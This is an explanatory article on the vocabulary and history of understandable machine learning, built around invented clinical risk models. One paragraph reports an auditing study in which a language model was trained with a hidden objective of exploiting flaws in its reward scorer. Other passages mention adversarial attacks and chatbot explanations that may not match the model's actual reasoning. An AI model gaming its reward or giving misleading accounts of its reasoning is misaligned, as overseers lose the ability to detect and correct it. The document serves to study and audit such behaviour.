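# Black box, glass box, interpretable, explainable: the words for understandable machine learning models, and whether clinicians and other users can act on them

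## What makes a machine learning model hard or easy to understand?

Researchers, regulators and companies use the labels "black box", "white box", "glass box", "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" to describe how well a person can understand the way a machine learning model arrives at its predictions. The labels matter most where people have to act on a prediction from a model they did not build, as nurses and doctors now often do. But the labels overlap, and one word often covers several different obstacles to understanding.

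### Models, features and training

A model here is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Each kind of fact it uses, such as a patient's age or respiratory rate, is called a feature. Many models also contain weights, numbers that set how much each feature counts towards the prediction.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that turn data into answers. *Why explainable machine learning matters for health* (Ordish and Hall, 2019), a discussion paper from the British health policy charity PHG Foundation, contrasts this with machine learning, which takes data and answers and produces the rules. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients will deteriorate gives a computer the records and outcomes of thousands of past patients. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit those outcomes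 as closely as possible. The developers can therefore know exactly how they trained a model without knowing why it made a particular prediction for a particular patient.

### Five systems, one patient

Five invented systems, with made-up numbers, illustrate the differences. Each gives the same hospital patient an 11% risk of deteriorating. The patient is 60, is breathing fast, and has high blood lactate, which can mean the tissues are short of oxygen.

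System A is a score with three features, each either present or absent. The screen shows its weights:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 (fast breathing) + 1.1 (high lactate) + 0.6 (age over 75)

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that the contributions of each sign can be added. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns them back into a probability. This patient has the first two signs, so the sum is −4 + 0.8 + 1.1 = −2.1, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^2.1), or about 11%, which anyone can check with a calculator. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of patient, so the entire model fits in a table of eight rows, with probabilities from 1.8% for someone with none of the signs to 18% for someone with all three.

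System B is the same score, but the vendor keeps the weights secret and the screen shows only "11%".

System C is an ensemble of 500 decision trees, which means it combines the numbers they produce. Each tree is a flowchart of tests, such as whether the lactate is above a certain level or the patient is over 60, and ends in a number. System C uses 300 features, and its screen, too, shows only "11%".

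System D is System C with a chart beside the number. A method called SHAP produces the chart, which starts from the average patient's risk of 4%, adds 3 percentage points for fast breathing and 5 for lactate, and subtracts 1 for age.

System E is a chatbot, a large language model trained to produce text. A nurse types in the patient's details, and the chatbot outputs "about 11%" and a paragraph of reasons that mentions the patient's breathing and lactate.

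System C's size is not unusual. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained tree ensembles on three medical datasets with 79, 333 and 2,185 features. The ensembles predicted better than both linear models and neural networks on all three.

### What the labels run together

| System | Can the user inspect the workings? | How complex are they? | Reasons added to the prediction | What the screen shows |
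|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Three features, four numbers | None | 11% and the weights |
| B | No | Same as A | None | 11% |
| C | No | 500 trees, 300 features | None | 11% |
| D | No | Same as C | SHAP chart | 11% and three shares |
| E | No | Typically billions of weights | Written paragraph | "About 11%" and the paragraph |

What the reader knows has no column, because it varies from one user to the next and belongs to no system.

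A nurse at the bedside sees only a percentage from System B or System C, and many people would call both systems black boxes. But the vendor of System B could make it understandable by publishing four numbers, while publishing all 500 of System C's trees would do little to help anyone understand it. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) applies her typology to healthcare. The first is secrecy by companies and states, as with System B. The second is that observers may lack the technical skill to read what is in front of them. The third is the scale of some models and the way machine learning algorithms operate, as with System C.

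Even System A can be opaque to a reader who lacks technical skill. A nurse unfamiliar with log-odds cannot tell that a weight of 1.1 triples the odds. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing the people who need to understand these systems, separates what they know from what they need, and what they know includes both the subject area and machine learning. A data scientist who understands System A's formula may not know, as an intensive care nurse might, that lactate also rises after a seizure, in which case the score might mislead.

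One can explain a single decision tree's prediction by showing the path that the patient took through the flowchart. In an ensemble of 500 trees, there are 500 paths, and if each involves ten tests, explaining one prediction this way means listing 5,000 tests. Lundberg and colleagues call this kind of report unhelpful for ensembles.

Small models are not always easy to understand. In the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the statistician Christoph Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and linear models with very few features, if he used it at all. Even a single weight can mislead when read without the others. Ordish and Hall repeat Molnar's example of a model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The weight for rooms can be negative, as if an extra room made a house cheaper, because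 floor area already accounts for size and buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms in a house of a given size.

A model that is easy to read can still give people a false idea of what drives a risk. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When they made the relationship nonlinear, a linear model trained on the outcome began to give weight to features that had nothing to do with it.

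What the screen shows also affects how easily users can understand a model. Copenhagen's emergency line has used a system that analyzes calls and displays an alert when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. The system did not show which part of the conversation had triggered the alert or how confident the prediction was. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system on its own recognized more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, but a randomized trial found no significant difference between dispatchers who had its help and those who did not. The dispatchers knew how well the system performed but still rarely acted adequately on its alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect a lack of trust, possibly caused by the missing reasons and the large number of false alarms. The trial could not separate the effects of these two factors, so it is weak evidence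 that showing reasons would have helped.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

System D's chart looks simple, but the arithmetic behind it takes some explaining, and readers easily get it wrong.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the patient's features, and the winnings are the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. In System D, that gap is 11 − 4 = 7 points, which equals the sum of the bars (3 + 5 − 1 = 7).

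The effect of one feature usually depends on the others, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. System A is small enough to show this by hand. A patient with none of the three signs has a risk of 1.8%. Adding fast breathing raises the risk by 2.1 points to 3.9%, and then adding high lactate raises it by 7.0 points to 10.9%. In the reverse order, lactate adds 3.4 points and breathing adds 5.7. There is no reason to prefer either order, and SHAP averages over all of them, which gives breathing 3.9 points and lactate 5.2. Together they make up the 9.1-point rise from 1.8% to 10.9%.

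Lundberg and Lee justify this way of dividing the credit with a uniqueness result. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only this one meets three conditions: the base value and the shares add up to the prediction; a missing feature gets a share of zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's share does not go down. The exact calculation for an arbitrary model runs through every subset of the features, and 300 features have about 10^90 subsets. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues later found an algorithm that gets the exact answer in a manageable time, which makes a chart like System D's practical.

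The shares are easy to misread, and Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* lists several misreadings. One is treating a share as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. The +5 for lactate does not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would take five points off the risk. It does not even guarantee that a higher lactate would have produced a higher prediction. Nor does it mean that lactate is causing the danger, since the model has learned correlations.

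The shares also depend on the comparison group. Molnar describes a model that gave one penguin a 21% chance of being female, against an average of 51%. When Molnar recalculated the shares using only penguins of the same species, body weight became the reason for the low figure. Similarly, if System D compared the patient with intensive care patients, whose average risk might be 15%, the same 11% risk would be below average and the bars would have to add up to −4 percentage points. The age bar is negative because the patient, at 60, is younger than the average patient in the comparison group, not because being 60 is protective.

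Finally, every feature gets a share. System D uses 300 features, but its chart shows only three, which already account for the full seven points. The shares of the other 297 must therefore add up to zero. The chart doesn't show whether they are all close to zero or whether large shares cancel out, such as +6 for kidney function and −6 for blood pressure, which a doctor would want to know.

### Global and local, built-in and post hoc

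Nearly all research on this subject uses two distinctions. The first is how much an explanation covers. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, and a local explanation accounts for one prediction. System A's formula is global, and anyone can use it to derive a local explanation, such as the sum for the 60-year-old patient, −4 + 0.8 + 1.1. System D offers only local explanations, in a chart that differs for each patient.

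Analysts can also explain System C globally. Molnar describes a common method, in which an analyst shuffles the values of a feature, such as lactate, among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. Analysts can also compute the SHAP shares for everyone and look at them together. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a mortality model built on 14,407 people, and found risk factors that are rare in the population but matter greatly for the few people who have them.

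The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. It is built in when the developer chooses a kind of model simple enough to follow, as with System A. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The explanation is post hoc when a separate method produces it after training, as with System D. Amann and colleagues use "interpretable" for the first and "explainable" for the second, but there are several rival definitions of those words.

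Post hoc explanations carry a risk that built-in ones largely avoid. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that post hoc explanations may not follow the true rationale of a prediction. Many of them approximate the model, and an approximation can be wrong for the patient in question. The exact SHAP calculation for trees removes the sampling error, but it still only summarizes how much each feature contributed to the prediction, which is not enough to reconstruct a model of 500 trees.

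The border between the two is not sharp. Molnar asks whether logistic regression, the family to which System A belongs, is really interpretable by design, since its weights need further processing before a reader can relate them to probabilities. In the worked example above, one of the first things a clinician would ask about System A is how many points fast breathing adds, and answering that from the printed weights takes another calculation.

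System E fits the scheme badly because the same model generates both the number and the paragraph of reasons, a piece of a word at a time, with no separate method for explaining the number. If the number comes first, the paragraph cannot have contributed to it, and even a paragraph that comes first and influences the number may not mention everything else that did. System D's bars are tied to its model's output by a formula, which System E's paragraph lacks, although most readers will find the paragraph much easier to follow than the bars.

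### Who is trying to understand the model

Whether a model counts as understandable depends on who wants to understand it and why. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) say people disagree about "explainable" and "interpretable" because several distinct communities use the words. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) group people by their role in relation to a system, and one of their examples is a system that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment.

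The developers of such a system need both its internal workings and explanations of individual predictions to improve it. Global methods suit them well. Clinicians enter the data, receive the output and are responsible for the treatment, so they mostly need reasons that apply to the patient they are treating. The patient may want to know why the doctor chose a treatment, or may want to challenge the choice. Tomsett and colleagues count the patient as a decision-maker alongside the medical staff, because the patient ultimately decides on the treatment. A parent may take that role for a child. Past patients whose records trained the model never see a prediction, but they are concerned about how the system uses their data.

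A hospital manager decides whether to buy the system and whether to keep it running. Explanations of individual predictions are little help with that, but a manager would want to know if a feature had started to make the predictions worse, for instance because a laboratory had changed its units. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to look for such faults in a model deployed in a hospital. Regulators and professional bodies examine a system before it goes into use or after something has gone wrong. They may have legal powers to see what a vendor hides from everyone else, in which case System B is the same to them as System A.

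## Where did "black box", "white box" and "glass box" come from?

The terms "black box", "white box" and "glass box" are older than machine learning, and for decades "black box" was not a criticism. Engineers called a device a black box when they studied it from the outside because they could not open it or did not need to.

### Black housings and the transistor

Many early electronic devices came in black metal cases. The word-history site Wordorigins gives examples in *black box* (2020). In 1932 a magazine described a "little black box" with typewriter-like keys, which an operator on a destroyer used to steer the crewless target ship USS *Utah*. In 1943 a newspaper reported on a small black box that aimed the guns of B-17 bombers. Flight recorders got their name the same way, although they are now orange. According to Wordorigins, people who used such devices generally did not understand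 how they worked, so the phrase came to cover any system known by its inputs and outputs. That is plausible, but the early quotations are all about actual boxes, so they do not show the meaning changing.

By July 1949 the technical sense was in print. Ryder and Kircher (1949), in *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, explained how to design circuits around the transistor, a new device that Bell Telephone Laboratories was making in small quantities. An engineer could do this without knowing the physics, they wrote, because any "black box" with the same electrical behavior at its terminals would act the same way. For small signals, four measured numbers are enough. If v₁ and i₁ are the voltage and current at the input, and v₂ and i₂ those at the output, then for an average transistor of the day

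v₁ = 530 i₁ + 290 i₂

v₂ = 34,000 i₁ + 19,000 i₂

with the four numbers in ohms.

Ryder and Kircher tried to ignore the transistor's physics, even though they called its operation "reasonably well understood" and printed a cutaway view of one. Calculating performance from the physics took many numbers that were hard to obtain, while measuring at the terminals was quick. But the physical details, they joked, had "sneaked in the back door after we barred the front". Several different circuit diagrams fit the same measurements, and the most convenient seemed to be the one closest to the physical device.

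### Ashby's sealed device

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this working habit into a theory. His textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), has a chapter on the black box. The chapter begins with an engineer who receives a sealed box, may apply any voltage to its input terminals, and has to deduce what he can about the contents from the output. Sometimes the problem was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. In another of Ashby's examples, the black box is a patient with brain damage, whose speech a clinician tests to work out which mechanisms are involved.

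To remove all prior knowledge, Ashby imagined a box that had fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter keeps a log, which Ashby called a protocol, of what he does and how the box responds. At 11:18 he does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11:19 he pushes a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. Ashby argued that everything anyone can learn about a black box comes from reworking a log like this, "all that, and nothing more". The experimenter can use regularities in the log to make predictions, but not to identify what is inside the box, because indefinitely many electrical networks can produce the same outward behavior, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had shown.

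Ashby's method would work quickly on System B, the three-feature score with secret weights. A hospital that knows which three signs the score uses can enter eight invented patients, one for each combination of signs, and record the eight percentages. It then has the whole model, apart from rounding. The method is impossible in practice for System C, because even if all 300 of its features were yes-or-no questions, the log would need about 10^90 patients.

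Ashby saw this difficulty and advised investigators of very large systems to be careful about what they ask for. A beginner might ask for the path of every star in a cluster of 20,000 and receive volumes of numerical tables. Usually the investigator really needs to know something like whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread out into a disc. A doctor who asked for all 5,000 tests behind one of System C's predictions would be making the same mistake as the beginner.

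How a machine appears also depends on what the observer can see. Ashby described two people studying a machine with two parts, A and Z. One can see both parts and predicts what A will do from Z's current state. The other cannot see Z but discovers that an earlier input predicts A's behavior equally well. They can disagree about whether the machine has a memory, even though both predict its behavior correctly.

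Ashby claimed that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes". Even a bicycle is one, because we can see every link between the pedals and the wheel but not the forces that hold the metal together. A child can learn to ride knowing only that pressing the pedals makes the wheels go round. By this standard, System A is also a black box even though its weights are on the screen, because nobody can tell from them why high lactate goes with deterioration. Since the term applies to every object, it doesn't single out a bad kind of machine. Ashby used it to draw attention to how an observer gets information about an object.

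### Wiener's white boxes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, had held similar ideas since the war. In a letter of June 1942, he described communication engineering as a field where people specify what an instrument does before anyone considers what is in the box. The index to Ashby's private journal at ashby.info (1951) records a meeting with Wiener in January 1951 and lists the next page as where Ashby first considered the theory of the black box.

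In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948), Wiener called "black box" and "white box" convenient expressions "of not very well determined usage", and then gave his own definitions. A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, but "for which we do not necessarily have any information" about the structure that performs it. A white box is a similar apparatus that engineers have built to a plan, to produce a relation between input and output that they chose beforehand.

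Wiener used both terms to describe a way of copying an unknown device. The analyst feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes. In the simplest case, the white boxes are chosen so that the product of any two different outputs averages zero over time and the square of each output averages one. Suppose the black box's output is 3w₁ + 0.5w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the outputs of two white boxes. Multiplying the black box's output by w₁ and averaging over time gives 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, the weight of the first white box. Feedback can adjust these weights automatically until the white boxes together do what the black box does. But Wiener noted that the internal structure of the copy may be "vastly different" from that of the original.

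Analysts of machine learning models now do something similar when they train a small, readable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate a large one. Wiener's caution applies here too. A short decision tree might match System C's predictions for every patient anyone tries and still work nothing like System C's 500 trees.

In *A General Black Box Theory*, the philosopher Mario Bunge (1963) set out a mathematical theory for any system that receives stimuli and gives responses, whether physical, biological or social. His examples include boxes that transmit their input perfectly, damp it or amplify it. Bunge called the theory "superficial" because it ignores both the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli, and said he built it to show what this outside view can and cannot do. The theory is poor at explanation. Someone who knows a box's properties and its input can usually work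 out the output, but working backwards from inputs and outputs to the kind of box that produced them often leaves infinitely many answers.

*Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020), a history based on the cyberneticians' personal writings and publications, supports Wiener's remark about loose usage. The black box began as an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs, and grew to include digital representations of the human brain and white boxes that might replicate black ones. Petrick attributes this variety to the many sciences and goals that cybernetics brought together. Of the writers quoted here, Bunge came closest to using the idea as a criticism, and he was criticizing his own theory rather than the box.

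### Glass boxes in the classroom

"Glass box" has a separate history in teaching. Peelle (1977), in *The Computer "Glass Box"*, proposed giving students very short programs, of about ten lines, and letting them read the code. Teaching software usually hid its code and put students through exercises. Peelle instead showed students the program behind one such exercise, a multiplication drill that picks two numbers between 1 and 20. They could predict what the program would do, run it and then change it. Students could see the code, and it was short and clear enough for them to understand.

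*The black box inside the glass box* (du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk, 1981) treated simplicity and visibility as separate virtues. Beginners learning a programming language have to form an idea of the machine that carries out their instructions. The paper called this idealized computer the "notional machine" and said it should have both virtues. It is simple if it has few parts, which interact in ways a beginner can easily understand. It is visible if the beginner can watch selected parts of it at work, for instance through a running commentary in words or pictures.

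The distinction also applies to predictive models. System B is simple but hidden, and publishing System C's trees would make them visible without simplifying the model. The term "glass box" seems to imply that a model is simple as well as visible, although glass only makes the contents visible.

Someone still has to choose what a glass box shows. In *Glass-boxing science*, Wylie (2020) looked at museums where visitors watch scientists through the glass walls of a laboratory. The visitors see real work, but in an incomplete and edited form, and Wylie describes the glass box as a kind of black box that contains a performance of scientific work. System D is somewhat similar, since its chart shows only three of 300 features.

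### White, glass and grey in engineering

Software testers use the colors to describe how much a tester knows about a program's internal workings. In black-box testing, the tester works from a description of what the program should do and checks its outputs without reading the code. In white-box testing, the tester reads the code and chooses inputs that will exercise particular parts of it. If a program should flag patients over 75, a black-box tester would try patients aged 74, 75 and 76. A white-box tester might notice a line that replaces a missing age with zero, and try a patient with no recorded age. A grey-box tester has partial knowledge, such as the layout of the database.

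Testers also call a white box a "glass box", which is a better metaphor because an actual white box isn't transparent either. A 1990 software engineering glossary from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, treats the two terms as synonyms. It defines a black box as a component whose contents are "unknown or irrelevant". The same program can be a black box to one tester and a white box to another.

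In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of changing systems from measurements, the colors describe how much prior knowledge goes into a model. *Nonlinear Black-Box Modeling in System Identification* (Sjöberg et al., 1995) sets out the scale. Engineers build a white-box model entirely from prior knowledge and physical insight. For a grey-box model, they have some physical insight but must estimate some of the numbers from data. For a black-box model, they use no physical insight and choose a flexible type of formula that has worked well before.

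A pharmacologist is using a grey-box model if they assume that the concentration of a drug in the blood falls according to C(t) = C₀e^(−kt) and estimate k from a patient's blood samples. System A would count as a black box, or nearly one. Its formula is very easy to read, but a training algorithm fitted that formula's general shape to hospital records, without using a theory of how patients deteriorate. A software tester can therefore call a model a glass box while a control engineer calls the same model a black box, and both are using their own terms correctly.

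### How machine learning took over the words

Sjöberg and colleagues counted neural networks among their black-box models without meaning the term as a criticism, but others in the 1990s were starting to use it as one. In 1996 the physician Jack Tu compared neural networks with logistic regression for predicting medical outcomes. He listed the networks' "black box" nature among their disadvantages, along with heavier computation and a tendency to overfit, which means learning chance patterns in the training data. A year later, Benítez, Castro and Requena published *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* and defended the networks against this criticism by showing that a common type is equivalent to a set of if-then rules. These networks were also a new kind of black box, because researchers could print out every weight but had trouble making sense of them.

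The statistician Leo Breiman used "black box" in both its old and new senses in his essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). At the start of the essay, the black box is nature. Facts about a patient go in, an outcome comes out, and statisticians want to predict the outcome or learn how nature produces it. Breiman complained that most of them began by assuming a fairly simple formula for the inside of the box. He preferred to treat the inside as unknown and look for whatever algorithm predicted best.

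Later in the essay, Breiman conceded that the most accurate algorithms are also black boxes, so a researcher who uses one is left with two black boxes, nature and the model. Breiman did not think this was a reason to avoid such algorithms, arguing that an accurate model gives more reliable information about nature than a simple model that predicts badly. To get this information from forests of decision trees, the family to which System C belongs, Breiman used the shuffling method that Molnar describes. Researchers still dispute whether readable models predict less accurately.

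The legal scholar Frank Pasquale brought "black box" to a much wider public with *The Black Box Society* (2015), about credit scores, search engines and finance. He liked the phrase's double meaning, because companies record people's behavior, as a flight recorder does, and hide what they do with the records. His main targets were trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and deliberate obfuscation, and he used "opacity" for remediable incomprehensibility. His account fits System B but not Breiman's forests, which are hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret.

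*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer, or known but impossible for humans to interpret. Many of the methods covered in surveys like this one don't examine the model's internals, although the surveys often refer to "opening" the black box. Like Wiener's white boxes, these methods send inputs to the model and build a simpler account of its outputs.

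"Glass box" gained ground in machine learning with InterpretML, a free software package that Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2019. They use "glassbox" for models that developers design to be interpretable, and "blackbox" for techniques that explain models of any other kind. Their main glassbox model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

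log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

System A has the same form, except that each of its contributions is a single number. Here each f can be a curve learned from the data, so a doctor could look at the curve for lactate and see at what level the predicted risk starts to climb. This is close to what Peelle had in mind, if there are only a few curves. A version with System C's 300 features would have 300 curves, all visible, but few people would call it simple.

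### Black-box and white-box access

Security researchers and auditors also use the words to describe access to a model. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs, while someone with white-box access also has the model's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier that ran on another company's servers. As in Wiener's copying method, they sent it inputs and trained a substitute model on its outputs. They then used the substitute to design small changes to images, and the original classifier misclassified 84% of the altered images.

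*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) applies the terms to audits. With black-box access, an auditor of a language model can type prompts and read the replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and the values it computes along the way, and can retrain it to see what changes. Grey-box access lies in between, and "outside-the-box" access covers things like training data and internal documents. These terms describe what a particular person may do with a model, so the developer can have white-box access to the same model that a customer can only query.

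A 2025 experiment shows why auditors care what access they get. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the automatic scoring used in training, such as a higher score for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that greater access helps, but four teams are very few. The successful teams had both the weights (white-box access) and the training data (outside-the-box access), so the result cannot show how much the weights helped on their own.

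Some developers publish their language models' weights, which gives anyone white-box access. Such a model can still be a black box in the sense that Tu and Breiman used. If System E ran on one, the hospital could keep a copy on its own server and look up any of its billions of weights, but nobody could tell why the chatbot gave this patient 11% just by reading the weights. Specialists could experiment on the internals and might find part of an answer. System B is the reverse, since its users have only black-box access to a model that would fit on an index card.

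## Where did "interpretable" and "explainable" come from?

The idea that a computer program should give reasons for its advice took hold in medicine in the 1970s. The programs were expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had helped to write and were not trained on past patients. Their builders used the word "explanation". Researchers who worked on learning from data preferred "comprehensible" and later "intelligible". "Interpretable" and "explainable" became the names of research fields only in the 2010s.

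### What MYCIN printed

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. It held hundreds of rules, most with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. To identify an organism, the program looked for rules that could do so, then for the facts those rules required, asking the doctor questions along the way.

Its explanations grew out of a tool for finding faults. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the first version, had added a command that showed the rule the program was using, written in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the team's history of the project, describes weekly meetings where the team realized that the same rule in English would tell a doctor why the program needed a piece of information. They could automate the translation because they had built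 every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, for instance that the organism is rod-shaped, and then gives the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN gives its broader goal, which is to use the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to find out where an established fact came from. MYCIN cites another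 rule for one such fact, but for the result of a laboratory stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could do this because it stored each consultation as a tree of goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The replies came from the steps the program had taken, whereas System D's SHAP chart only summarizes what 500 decision trees did.

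The team hoped that explanations would provide "transparency" and encourage doctors to accept the program. In their survey of 200 physicians almost ten years later, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program. But the survey collected only opinions, so it could not show whether explanations would change what physicians did.

### What the explanations left out

An accurate trace of a program's steps can still fail to answer a doctor's question. In 1979 William Swartout of MIT had medical students and fellows try a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. They asked their questions aloud and Swartout answered them himself. When one user asked why the program had recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive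 to the drug.

The program could not have given that answer. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows what it could print: if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Nothing in the code recorded that high calcium, like digitalis, makes it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will take over setting its rhythm. The programmer needed that fact to write the program, but the program could run without it. The printed output also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a thyroid condition to a list, which Swartout thought would confuse a physician.

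Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program itself. It started from facts about digitalis and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. It recorded how each step followed from these and took its justifications from that record. Swartout rejected the easier method of storing ready-made sentences next to the code, because a programmer can change the code without changing the sentences, so the two may not match. System E's paragraph of reasons has a similar weakness.

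William Clancey found the same gap when he used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The explanations helped them surprisingly little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule mentions neither fact. A student who learns only the rule can't judge when an exception makes sense. MYCIN also tried its rules in the order people had entered them. If a student asked why it had inquired about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

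The experts could not always supply the missing reasons either. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling conscious steps. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales". They help a later reader understand why someone wrote a rule, but do not prove the rule correct. The problem is worse for a system like System C, whose 500 trees have no author to ask.

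### Comprehensible and intelligible

Early machine learning researchers hoped to avoid this problem. According to Duch, Setiono and Zurada, the field's explicit goal at the start was to discover rules that people could express in natural language, similar to those a human expert might create. Ryszard Michalski made this a formal requirement in 1983 with his comprehensibility postulate. He held that what a program learns should resemble, in meaning and structure, the description an expert would give after seeing the same cases, and that each part should be comprehensible as a single chunk of information and directly interpretable in natural language. System A would meet this requirement only in part, because a doctor would recognize its three signs but would not describe a patient in log-odds.

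Michalski's postulate concerns the form of the result. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, was more interested in what people could do with it. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, had defined an expert system as a source of both "advice and explanation", and in 1988 he set out three criteria for machine learning:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
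- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

System C's training algorithm meets the weak criterion. System A's arguably meets the strong one, because it produces a short formula. A researcher could test whether it also meets the ultra-strong one by giving one group of nurses the past patients' records and another group both the records and the formula, then comparing how well the two groups judge new patients without looking anything up.

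Nobody ran such a test for about thirty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits the first demonstration to Stephen Muggleton and colleagues. Their participants could not work out a certain kind of relationship from examples alone, but could apply it correctly after studying the definition a program had learned.

Rules learned by a program can also do harm. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used such rules to teach people simple two-player games. Compared with people who taught themselves, learners did significantly better when the rules fell within a "cognitive window", roughly meaning that people could take them in and apply them in their heads, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. Both kinds of rules were explicit and symbolic, so Michie's strong criterion would not have separated the helpful ones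 from the harmful ones.

Michie's test has become relevant again because chatbots explain themselves fluently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a language model's explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion, and recommends checking whether people can use what they have been taught.

In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke used "intelligible" for models with a separate curve for each feature. The Explainable Boosting Machine belongs to this family of models, which has been called intelligible, explainable, interpretable and glass-box.

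The term "interpretable" has no single origin. In his 2001 essay, Breiman used "interpretability" roughly to mean simplicity. In research on fuzzy systems, which reason with vague terms like "high fever", Mencar calls a piece of information interpretable if its meaning matches what people already know. Researchers who study rule learning have used the word for rules that a specialist can read. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) says the main advantage of rules is that experts can interpret them directly without knowing anything about machine learning. *Comprehensibility of Data Mining Algorithms*, an encyclopedia entry, says patterns should be understandable to ordinary people, not only specialists, because most decision-makers are not experts in data mining.

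### "Explainable AI", from a war game to DARPA

The phrase "explainable AI" came from Full Spectrum Command, a video game that trained US Army captains to lead about 120 simulated soldiers in a city. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game. Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, gives this paper as its earliest citation for the abbreviation XAI.

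When the player ordered a platoon to clear a building, for example, the software split the order into tasks for squads, then smaller teams, then individual soldiers. It could then be hard to see how a soldier's behavior followed from the order. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the software for their own mistakes. So during the review after a mission, a trainee could click on any soldier and choose questions from a menu about what the soldier's platoon was doing. Van Lent and colleagues named MYCIN as one of the models for this feature, and said that doctors had been unwilling to accept a program's diagnosis on faith. As with MYCIN, people had written the software's tactical knowledge by hand, so "explainable AI" did not yet refer to machine learning.

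It acquired that meaning through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA invited proposals for its Explainable Artificial Intelligence program in August 2016 and started the program in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had found MYCIN's explanations inadequate, worked on the psychology team.

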